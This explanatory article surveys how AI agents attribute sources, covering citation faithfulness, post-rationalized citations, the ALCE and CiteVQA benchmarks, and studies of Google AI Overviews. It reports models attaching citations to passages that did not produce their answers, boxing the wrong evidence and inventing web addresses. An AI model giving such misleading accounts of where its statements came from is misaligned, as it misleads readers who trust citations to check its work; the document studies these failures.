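# How AI agents attribute their sources: using information correctly and saying where it came from

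## Using a source and citing it

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. Before it answers, it calls tools (a search engine, a database, sometimes another model), reads the results, and calls more tools if the results are not enough. People use agents to answer search queries, summarise files and write long research reports. Many agents cite their sources, usually with small numbered links after a sentence. Source attribution means linking a statement to the place it came from. It is often the reader's only practical way to check what the agent wrote, because the agent may have opened dozens of pages and the reader sees only a paragraph and a few links.

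Most readers assume from such a link that the page supports the sentence and that the agent got the sentence from the page. The link doesn't guarantee either. Even when an answer is correct, the linked page may not contain it, and when the page does contain it, the model may have written the same sentence without the page. Readers want to know the sentence's *provenance*, meaning where the information came from and how it reached the answer.

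### Two stores, one text

A language model draws on two stores of information. Its *parametric knowledge* is the information stored in its numerical weights, or parameters, during training, which it can use without consulting a document. Its *context* is the text it can read while answering: the question, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents, and the output of tools. The common way to fill the context is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a collection for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt. An agent retrieves information repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent plans the work, starts subagents that search in parallel, reads their findings, and then either searches further or writes.

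A model generates text the same way whatever is in its context. It uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), emits one, and repeats. This calculation doesn't label tokens as coming from a passage or from training. If the date of a treaty is in both, the date in the answer doesn't show whether the model drew on the passage, its training, or both. When the model writes its own citation markers, it predicts them the same way, so they aren't a record of which sources it used.

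To find out whether a fact came from the model's memory or the retrieved passages, a researcher has to change one of them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers that contained a number, usually a date, replaced that number with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. A model that now gives the false number took it from the passages, while one that repeats the original took it from memory, since no passage contains it any longer. Across six open models of roughly 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest.

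These rates can vary with the size of the error in the passage. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. The model apparently relies more on its memory when the passage is absurd. We can learn little from this test about the ordinary case, in which passage and memory agree. Models also don't always use the facts they have in memory. The same Qwen model could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it followed the falsified passage. The more troubling result for a reader is that, in the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, which is within a few percentage points of the rate for claims from the passages.

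### Five questions about one sentence

Take a single sentence from an agent's answer, with one or more links after it. There are five separate things to ask.

1. Is the sentence right? This is *answer correctness*, and the links have no bearing on it.
2. Does the cited source support the sentence? This is *citation correctness*.
3. Did that source influence the model in producing the sentence? A citation has *citation faithfulness* when its source both supports the sentence and influenced it.
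4. Among the several sources in the context, is the sentence assigned to the one that supports it? This is *source ownership*.
5. If there are several sources, does each have its own evidence, or do they all copy one origin? This is *source independence*.

A sentence can pass any one of these tests and fail the next. A false sentence may be cited correctly if the source itself is wrong. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer with an incomplete citation. The question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. An agent that gives the date and cites only the report of the coup is right, but its citation doesn't show the reader that Kinshasa is the capital. An agent gets ownership wrong when it has the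 supporting document in its context but links to another one, and an agent that has called a dozen tools has a dozen possible sources to confuse. Sources may also lack independence. Five news pages that rewrite one press release amount to one source, and agents that pass findings to each other can create the same kind of repetition.

Whether a source influenced an answer is hard to establish, because the text doesn't show it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of Germany. The model has two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and Document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites Document 1.

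Suppose a model produces identical outputs in two runs, each citing Document 1. In the first run, it took the answer from Document 1. In the second, it answered from parametric knowledge and then cited Document 1, which happened to agree. Both citations are correct, but only the first is faithful. Wallat's group calls the second *post-rationalization*, which means producing an answer first and then attaching a citation to a passage that looks suitable. If the model also cites Document 2 merely because it contains the word "Berlin", that citation is both wrong and unfaithful. A reader who opens Document 2 will notice the error, but opening Document 1 won't reveal that its citation was post-rationalized.

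Conversely, a document can influence an answer without supporting it. A document that mentions only that Bonn is no longer the capital might help steer the model to Berlin without naming Berlin. Citing it would honestly disclose that influence, but would not show that Berlin is the capital.

The definition that Wallat and colleagues give has three parts. Let *A* be the set of documents retrieved as context, and let *s* be a statement in the answer that expresses a claim *c*. A citation of document *a* for *s* is faithful if

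- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *c*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *c*.

The preprint of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) already distinguished a statement from its underlying claim, but its definition did not yet mention the claim and applied the last two conditions to the statement as printed. The linked words are often a fragment such as "tallest", which no document can support until someone fills in that the emperor penguin is being compared with other penguins.

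No single test can establish whether the causal condition holds, so the published version describes two signs that it does. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the answer should change, or the model should reach it by some other route. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same. Wallat's group checked this second sign by planting phrases from the answer in unrelated documents. Abbas and colleagues in effect tested for the first sign by swapping numbers.

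Researchers disagree about whether a cited source must have influenced the sentence or only needs to support it, because they disagree about what citations are for. Buchmann and Gurevych treat citations as aids to verification, so they think a model should cite a relevant document even when it already holds the fact in its parameters. Wallat and colleagues want a sentence written from memory to carry either no citation or one that names "model memory" as the source. The first view seems sufficient for a reader who opens the link and can judge what is there. It is much weaker for a reader who trusts the sentence because of the source's name and does not open the link, or for one who opens a long legal or medical document and cannot easily tell whether it supports the sentence.

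### Three ways of producing a citation

The simplest method is for the model to write its citations along with the answer, using a prompt that contains numbered passages and an instruction to cite them. This takes one pass, and the model at least has the passages in its context while it writes, but there is no guarantee that a cited passage influenced the sentence it is attached to. The usual training doesn't help much either. In 2026, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* compared search agents with their base models and found that training that rewarded right answers made no measurable change in citation faithfulness. The rewards didn't take into account whether the cited passage produced the sentence.

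A second method chooses the evidence before writing. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) splits the work into three steps. The model first copies the spans of source text it will need, then sorts them into groups, one for each planned sentence. Finally, it writes each sentence with the matching group highlighted and the earlier sentences in view, and the highlighted spans become the citation. On long-form questions, an automatic checker classified 49.8% of sentences as supported when the model cited as it wrote, and 89.3% under the best variant of the new method. The cited text also shrank from about 2,150 tokens per sentence to 48, so readers have much less to search. On summaries of several documents, though, the share of supported sentences fell from 88.7% to 79.5% or lower. It is easier to find support for a sentence in a whole document than in short spans.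 Selecting evidence first makes it more likely that the source influenced the answer, but does not prove it, since the model could choose a span because it agrees with what the model was already likely to write without the source.

The remaining option is to write first and add citations afterwards. In Anthropic's research system, a separate "CitationAgent" receives the finished report and the collected documents, then finds the places where citations belong. Wallat and colleagues call citations added afterwards "unfaithful to the model by design". That is fair if it means that the citing step has no information about how each sentence was produced. It would be too strong to claim that the cited pages never mattered, since in a system like Anthropic's the agents gathered those documents before the writing began. Methods that trace sources afterwards from signals inside the model, such as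 its hidden states or attention patterns, are a partial exception. *C²-Cite* (2026) says these methods offer fine-grained interpretability but require extra computation.

Adding citations afterwards can do well when judged only on whether the sources support the text. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this approach with citing while writing, using one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for nearly every method. On one set of open-domain questions, the more elaborate method of adding citations afterwards recovered 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for the equivalent method that cited while writing. On a fact-checking set, citing while writing was far more accurate (94% against 75%) but covered only 27% of the reference citations, against 74%. Saxena's group recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes work. This need not conflict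 with Wallat's verdict, because they measured support and coverage, not whether a source had any influence on what the model wrote.

### Measuring support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, which later work on citations adopted. Its core test is whether an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is a source and *s* is a sentence.

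The AIS paper's example is a chat about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison, in which the system states "he was 25 years old". The judge can't test that sentence alone, so they first use the conversation to work out that it means Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age at the release. The sentence still passes, even though the judge has to calculate his age by subtraction. AIS deliberately doesn't assess whether the source is true or good, which is left to other measures, so an answer can be fully attributable and still be false.

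Human judges are slow and expensive. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the judging with a benchmark called ALCE, which has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and source passages of 100 words. ALCE is still commonly used. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers and 300 evaluation metrics and found only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used, one of which was ALCE.

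ALCE grades citations on recall and precision. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences whose cited passages together fully support them. A sentence with no citation scores zero. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support a fully supported sentence. A citation scores zero if its sentence fails recall, or if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it just as well.

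Here is an invented answer of four sentences and five citations, with letters for the passages.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | A, which states this | Yes | A |
| It became the capital again 41 years after West Germany chose Bonn. | B, which dates the choice of Bonn to 1949; C, which dates Berlin's return to 1990 | Yes, together | B and C |
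| In 1991 parliament voted to move from Bonn to Berlin. | D, which states this; E, which states only that parliament sat in Bonn | Yes, from D | D |
| Parliament moved in 1999. | None | No | None |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. The citations to passages B and C both count because neither passage is enough without the other. The citation to E doesn't count because D fully supports the sentence by itself. The last sentence is true, but it doesn't count toward recall because it has no citation. Adding a link to an unrelated page would leave recall unchanged and lower precision to 4/6, or 67%.

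Passage E shows a weakness in the rule, because it supports part of its sentence and a careful human writer might well cite it. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes such a case, in which ALCE marks a reasonable citation as redundant because it supports only one of the claims in the sentence. But if two passages each support the whole sentence, the rule counts both, since people often cite more than the minimum for an important claim.

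Evaluations also need to measure answer correctness alongside citation quality. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying out the top search result and citing it, whether or not it answered the question. They also found that answers could be correct but poorly cited. In one test, ChatGPT answered a dataset's questions without documents, and a program then attached the closest matching passage to each sentence. Correctness was nearly as high as with documents (38.3 against 40.4 on their scale), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. The sentences were often right but resembled no passage in the collection. The matching was cruder than the methods Saxena's group tested later, which probably explains much of the difference between the two groups' results.

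### Entailment models and model judges

To decide whether a passage supports a sentence, ALCE uses an *entailment model*, which is trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the second follows from the first. The model takes the cited passages as the first text and the sentence as the second, and returns 1 if the sentence follows and 0 if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues compared its outputs with human annotators' judgments and found that they matched 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Agreement on precision is lower partly because the model cannot detect partial support.

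The other common instrument is a *model judge*, a general language model given written grading instructions. Anthropic used one to score its research agent from 0 to 1, with separate criteria for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and tool use. A model judge can handle long reports and explain its scores, and Anthropic found that a single call to one model agreed best with human graders. But a judge has the same weaknesses as other language models when it reads sources. Buchmann and Gurevych warn that the accuracy of automatic evaluators can fall to around 50% in complex cases, which can be no better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

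They avoid this problem by using questions whose correct answers and necessary documents are known in advance, and by grading citations only when the answer is correct. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the 18 models, cited the right document every time when a single document contained the answer. On questions that required a chain of two to four documents, it answered 68.6% correctly, and in those correct answers it cited 87.0% of the required documents. Even a strong model therefore omits some necessary citations when its answer is correct, and this measurement does not depend on a judge.

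Neither instrument measures influence. Abbas and colleagues tested whether an entailment model could separate claims that came from memory from claims that came from the passages, and it did no better than chance on any of the six models. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the passage does support the claim and the check passes. That seems right for ordinary use, where even a perfect entailment model would pass such claims. But it does not quite explain their own result. They had removed the true number from every passage, so each claim from memory contradicted the passage it cited and should have received a low support score. The entailment model instead scored those claims slightly higher on average than the others (0.329 against 0.214 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model). Part of the failure therefore comes from the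 entailment model missing a changed date, and a better one could fix that part.

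## Right answers with the wrong passage marked: CiteVQA

In the ALCE benchmark, a citation points to a passage of 100 words, which a reader can check in a few seconds. But people also give agents contracts, annual reports and scientific papers that run to dozens of pages, and a link to the whole file leaves the reader to search for the evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can point to the exact place, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages. The model has to answer each question and, for each piece of evidence, give the page number and the coordinates of a box around it. Each box should enclose one whole *element*, meaning a paragraph, table, figure or note.

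About half of the questions (987) concern a single document. The others come with several documents. In 487 of these, one document holds all the evidence, and in 423 the model has to combine evidence from more than one.

### Finding the evidence an answer needs

Ma and colleagues built the questions almost entirely with software. A parsing program divided each page into elements and recorded their positions. An agent running on a strong model then searched the elements for related facts on different pages and grouped these facts into an "evidence package". A model wrote a question and an answer from each package, following templates based on real questions from existing datasets.

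The questions then went through two filters. The first kept only questions that a model could answer from images of the evidence alone, which removed those with missing evidence. The second removed questions that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, could answer without any document.

The last step identifies the elements that the answer depends on. The software masks one element of the package at a time and puts the question to a strong model again. If the model now fails, the masked element is *crucial evidence*. Suppose a package contains a paragraph with a company's revenue for 2023, a table with its revenue for 2024, and a chart of its share price. If the question is how much revenue grew, the model fails without the paragraph and fails without the table, but manages without the chart. The paragraph and the table are therefore crucial. (The news report The Decoder's *AI models often give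 the right answers* describes this step as removing whole documents, which is a mistake.)

Masking one element at a time can miss duplicated evidence. If a paragraph and a table both give the 2023 figure, the model can still answer when either one is masked, so neither gets the label. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) use a graded version of the method on a much larger set of documents in *DocAttriBench*. They mask each element in turn, measure how far the average log-probability of the known answer's tokens falls, and assign the answer to the element that causes the largest fall. They drop a question if the largest fall is small or if two elements nearly tie, which should remove most cases of duplicated evidence.

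CiteVQA's labels look good on the whole. Experts who inspected 200 of the questions rated the crucial evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average. But the labels record what one model needed to answer, so they can't show what a different model used when it took the test.

### The strict score

CiteVQA's main measure is *Strict Attributed Accuracy*, or SAA, which combines three grades.

- The *answer grade* runs from 0 to 5. A model judge assigns it by comparing the answer with the reference answer.
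- *Recall* is the share of the crucial elements that the model's boxes match. A box matches an element if it is on the same page and their overlap is at least 0.5, where overlap means the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
- *Relevance* also runs from 0 to 5. The judge looks at the cropped regions alongside the answer and grades how well they support it.

An answer scores 1 if

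answer grade ≥ 4, and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6),

and 0 otherwise. A model's SAA is the percentage of questions on which it scores 1.

The overlap rule accepts somewhat inaccurate boxes. A box of exactly the right size still matches if it sits a third of its height too low, because the area it shares with the element is half the total area the two cover. The recall threshold is harder to meet when there are few crucial elements. A model has to match the only element if there is one, both if there are two, and two if there are three. A model can also pass under the relevance condition by citing good evidence outside the labelled elements.

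One of the paper's examples is about a contract that the parties can renew for up to five more years. The question asks for the hourly rates of the Technical Lead and the Programmer in each of those years. The crucial evidence is a table headed "Contract Optional Years", in which the Technical Lead's rate rises from $170 to $194 and the Programmer's from $147 to $167.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave all ten rates correctly and drew a box around this table. Its answer grade of 5 met the first condition. It matched all of the crucial evidence, so its recall was 1, and its relevance grade was 5. Either of those alone would have met the second condition, so its overall score was 1.

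GPT-5.4 gave the same ten rates and also received an answer grade of 5. But its box enclosed a different price table, which lists $145 for the first year instead of $170. Recall was 0 and relevance was 1, so the response could not pass on either measure and scored 0. Ma and colleagues call a right answer with the wrong region cited an *attribution hallucination*. It is a failure of citation correctness, because a reader who followed the box would find a table that contradicts the answer.

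### Results for strong and weak models

Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. The table gives overall results for six of them. The answer and relevance grades are multiplied by 20 to put them on a scale of 100. "Page recall" is the percentage of pages with crucial evidence for which the model cited the right page, regardless of where on the page it drew its box.

| Model | Answer grade | Page recall | Recall | Relevance | SAA |
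|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 75.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 67.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 90.3 | 27.4 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Judged on answers alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus are practically tied. Their strict scores are 76.0, 59.0 and 17.5.

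The answer figure is an average grade, while SAA is a percentage of questions, so the 68-point gap between them for Qwen3.6-Plus doesn't mean that it gave a right answer with a wrong citation on 68% of the questions. A model that earned a 4 on every answer and cited perfectly would have an answer figure of 80 and an SAA of 100.

The averages do set limits, though, if we assume the judge gives whole-number grades, so that an answer below the threshold gets at most a 3. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 4.3 out of 5, so at least about 65% of its answers must have earned a 4 or 5. Only 17.5% of its answers passed the strict test, so at least about 73% of its right answers had no acceptable citation. The same calculation puts that share between 13% and 41% for GPT-5.4 and between 0% and 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problem is therefore severe for Qwen3.6-Plus, but the published averages don't establish how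 severe it is for the two stronger models.

Citing gets harder when the evidence is in several documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 68.9% on single documents and 55.3% when it had to combine documents. Extra material also makes answers worse. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B's answer grade rose from 53.3 to 66.7 when it received only the document with the evidence instead of several. This experiment changed how much the model had to search, not how it cited, so it doesn't support The Decoder's conclusion that accurate source information directly improves answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriSwarm*, found a similar effect when they raised the number of irrelevant pages from 2 to 32. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.6 points for three small models that read all the pages together, but by only 1.9 points in a system where a separate subagent inspected each page and a lead agent saw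 only the relevant ones.

### Wrong evidence or misplaced boxes

A model could fail the strict test because it never found the evidence and answered from memory or another passage, which casts doubt on the answer. It could also fail because it read the right table but couldn't correctly give the table's position as four numbers, which mostly just makes the link to the source unreliable.

Ma and colleagues argue that the failures come from citing the wrong evidence, and they sort failed answers into four groups to support this. Slightly misdrawn boxes account for only 1% to 5% of failures, a wrong page or wrong element for 35% to 52%, and wrong answers for the rest. A box counts as a "wrong element" only if its overlap with every crucial element is below 0.3 and less than half of the smaller box lies inside the larger. They say such a box has little or nothing to do with the evidence, so sloppy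 drawing can't explain the failure.

I think this rules out less than they suggest.

The sorting excludes small drawing errors, but a model that can't use coordinates at all would put its box elsewhere on the page and be counted in the "wrong element" group. The "wrong page" group has a similar problem because it includes answers with no box. The relevance grade doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong passage or failed to mark the right one either, because the judge is instructed to deduct marks for misaligned crops.

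GPT-5.4's answer about the contract fits the second explanation better. Its text names the "Contract Optional Years" table and its ten rates match that table, so the model almost certainly read the right table and then boxed the wrong one. Guessing from memory is also unlikely to explain most of the benchmark, because the filter removed questions answerable without a document. But the filter used only one model, and Ma's group acknowledge that other models may have seen some of these public PDFs in training.

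Image resolution also affects the scores. Halving the number of pixels per page lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's answer grade from 72.3 to 66.8 and its SAA from 22.5 to 11.8. Many open models received shrunken pages, which may explain part of their deficit. It can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus, because both received full-resolution pages.

The most direct test comes from Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*. They used the 719 single-document questions whose PDFs were still available and matched the labels. Six open models answered each question twice, once giving coordinates for the evidence and once quoting it word for word. Separate software then compared each quotation with images of the document's elements and cited the best match.

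Recall was at most 8.1% when the models gave coordinates and between 25.9% and 46.9% when they gave quotations. With quotations, the share of right answers that failed the strict test dropped from 82–97% to 39–65%. Answer grades barely changed for five of the six models. For these models, a large part of what CiteVQA records as attribution hallucination therefore comes from requiring coordinates. Some did not attempt the format. Qwen3-VL-30B produced a readable box in only a third of its responses, and in the others it typically described the location in words, using page numbers, section titles or table names.

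Some of the improvement comes from the matching software, and Liu and colleagues ran controls to measure how much. For Qwen3.5-27B, recall was 7.8% with the original boxes and 22.9% when they moved each box to the nearest element on its page. Recall was 25.8% when they searched with the question alone, 40.5% with the question and the model's answer, and 44.5% with the quotations. For three of the six models, searching with the question and answer gave higher recall than searching with the quotations.

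Liu's group conclude that the models' language already contains information about where the evidence is. The control with the answer, which is a form of adding citations afterwards, is weak support because a correct answer recalled from training would lead the software to the same table. The quotations are better support, since searching with them found evidence that the other search missed, but only 15% to 40% of them were exact copies of text within one element. The software also returns a match for every quotation, even an invented one. Even with quotations, more than a third of each model's right answers lacked acceptable evidence, most often because the model never quoted the necessary passage.

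Liu's group did not run the experiment on closed models, so nobody can yet divide the failures of GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.6-Plus in this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall shows that a model can learn to give coordinates. De Grandis and colleagues also trained small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the task and improved them by more than 20 points, enough to overtake models four times their size without that training at locating evidence.

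Zhao and colleagues report some of the most recent CiteVQA results, from November 2026, on 1,175 of the questions. They did not use SAA, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. In their multi-agent system, GPT-5.1 answered 66.3% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 62.5%, but their boxes overlapped the true regions by an average of only 16.2% and 8.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B, after training for the task, answered only 52.7% correctly but marked the evidence more accurately, with an overlap of 32.7%. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of these, so 76.0 may no longer be the best a model can do.

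## Google's AI Overviews: more accurate, less supported

Google's AI Overviews are short summaries, written by a version of its Gemini model, that appear above the ordinary search results with links to web pages. Google has to find the source documents itself, whereas CiteVQA gives them to the model, and users see the summaries whether or not they wanted an AI to answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) puts the audience for AI Overviews at 2.5 billion people a month.

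### An earlier test of search tools

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked eight AI search tools to identify articles from excerpts. The researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy, because they chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results.

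Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) graded 1,600 responses from AI search tools by hand on whether the article, the publisher and the link were right. Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The article combines the three grades into this one rate but gives separate counts for some tools. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source in 115 of 200 responses. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and never declined to answer. In Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 links led to error pages, and it often made up an address even when it named the right article.

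Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, so a tool may have been unable to read the article. That excuses the tool for not finding the article, but hardly for inventing a web address for it.

Dead links seem to be much rarer in AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, failed to capture text from fewer than 1% of the cited pages they tried to collect, excluding social media. The comparison is loose because the Tow Center tested Google's Gemini chatbot on a different task. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a less encouraging test by Wired, in which some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Readers can spot a dead link with one click, but it takes them much longer to find out that a working page doesn't contain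 what the overview states.

### Oumi's two rounds

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that builds a claim-checking model, to test AI Overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in February 2026. Google switched to Gemini 3 in between, as it reported in *The latest AI news we announced in January*.

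The Times published the results in April. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* and Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* give the same figures from it. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

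Oumi's own account of how it judged support, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), changes this calculation slightly. Software ran each search, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and opened the links. Most links in an AI Overview point to a *text fragment*, a particular passage on the page. Oumi kept only overviews whose links were all of this kind and whose passages it could find. GPT-5 compared each answer with the reference answer. Oumi's model, HallOumi++, compared every claim in the overview with the linked passages, and the whole overview failed if any claim was unsupported.

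These requirements left 1,609 overviews by Gemini 3. Of these, 91% were correct, and 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi compared the two models using only the 158 searches that gave usable overviews in both rounds.

| Share of the 158 searches | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |

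The 37% and 56% are therefore shares of all the searches, which the press misreported as shares of the correct answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. On either reading, the share of answers that were both correct and supported fell by 14 points.

The 158 searches weren't a random sample, and they make up less than 4% of the searches. If they were random, a fall of that size would be about two and a half times its standard error, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. Gemini 3's accuracy gain on these 158 is too small to distinguish from chance.

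GPT-5 graded only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ graded everything in the overview. An overview can therefore give the requested date, link to a page that confirms it, and still be rated unsupported because of an extra detail about something else. In one of the Times's examples, which Search Engine Land repeats, Google gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a former baseball player, but the wrong date of death. Oumi's figures don't separate unsupported answers from unsupported extra details, so they don't establish The Decoder's conclusion that there is often "simply no way to verify an answer" from Google's links.

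An overview can also link to a good source and still get the answer wrong. The Decoder repeats an example in which an overview stated that there was no record of cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's own website, which lists him as a member.

### Google's objections

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the Times that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for.

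He is right about the errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect reference answers, an uneven mix of topics and redundant questions, and Google now prefers the paper's corrected set of 1,000 questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the original and corrected sets. A better reply is that reference answers affect only the accuracy grade. HallOumi++ checks support by comparing the overview with the linked passages, so a wrong reference answer can't make a claim count as unsupported.

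The objection about ordinary searches is stronger. The Decoder points out that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary screening, so it should produce more errors than everyday use. This undermines estimates like the one in *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026), which applies the 9% error rate to half of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches and gets 225 billion false or misleading summaries a year. Oumi didn't measure the error rate on everyday searches, and Xu and colleagues got an overview for only 13.7% of the trending queries they tried. But question difficulty doesn't explain why support fell, because Oumi compared the two models on the same questions.

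A third objection, common among readers of the Times article, is that one AI was grading another. Webb responds with a hand check of 25 accurate overviews, a small sample, in which HallOumi++ made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives. Agnoli and colleagues checked an older, public version of the model against human coders on 100 statements. Its judgements matched theirs on 81, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the humans found support that the model had missed. If HallOumi++ has the same bias, Oumi's figures for support are too low in both rounds, though the change between rounds would be less affected. Webb also doesn't explain how Oumi counted claims that HallOumi++ labelled "common knowledge", which many readers wouldn't expect a link to prove.

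### One claim in nine

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu's group ran 55,393 trending queries from Google Trends and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages.

Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support, which Petrova (2026) reported as about one in nine in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. Most of these claims (7.0% of the total) didn't appear on any cited page, such as a statement that the ticket site AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although according to its source the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

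The 11% figure and Oumi's 56% count different things, so the lower one isn't necessarily better. The table shows both, along with a study of health questions.

| | Webb | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | SimpleQA questions | Trending queries | Health questions |
| Text used for checking | Linked passages | Full text of cited pages | Cited pages |
| Claims checked per overview | 3.0 | 13.1 | 3.5 |
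| Claims with support | 67% | 89.0% | 47.1% |
| Overviews with full support | 39% (and correct) | 41.9% | Not given |

Most of the contrast comes from whether support is counted by claim or by whole overview. An overview with 13 claims is fully supported only if all 13 are. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of support, only about 22% of such overviews would be fully supported. The actual figure is 41.9%, because unsupported claims cluster in some overviews, but most overviews still contain at least one. Xu's result is therefore close to Oumi's when counted by whole overview. The close match is partly a coincidence, since Xu's overviews contained four times as many claims. Oumi's share of unsupported claims is still three times as high as Xu's, at 33% against 11%.

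The type of query probably explains some of this remaining difference. Two-thirds of the trending queries were about sports or entertainment, and recent news pages tend to state facts on those topics plainly, while SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts.

Oumi also defined support more strictly. If the linked passage gives a musician's birth date and the next paragraph gives the birthplace, an overview that mentions both fails Oumi's test but passes Xu's. Xu's group also accepted support from any page the overview cited, even if the support was vague. One claim counted as vaguely supported although it gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars that its source had given for the 2025 ceremony.

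On the other hand, some of Xu's 11% may be an artefact of how the researchers collected sources. They didn't collect social media pages or videos, and if those sources supported every affected claim, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the crawler reached them, so fewer than half of the claims about climate and weather were marked as supported. The checker itself matched human labels on 98 of 100 claims, and both of its errors were marking unsupported claims as supported.

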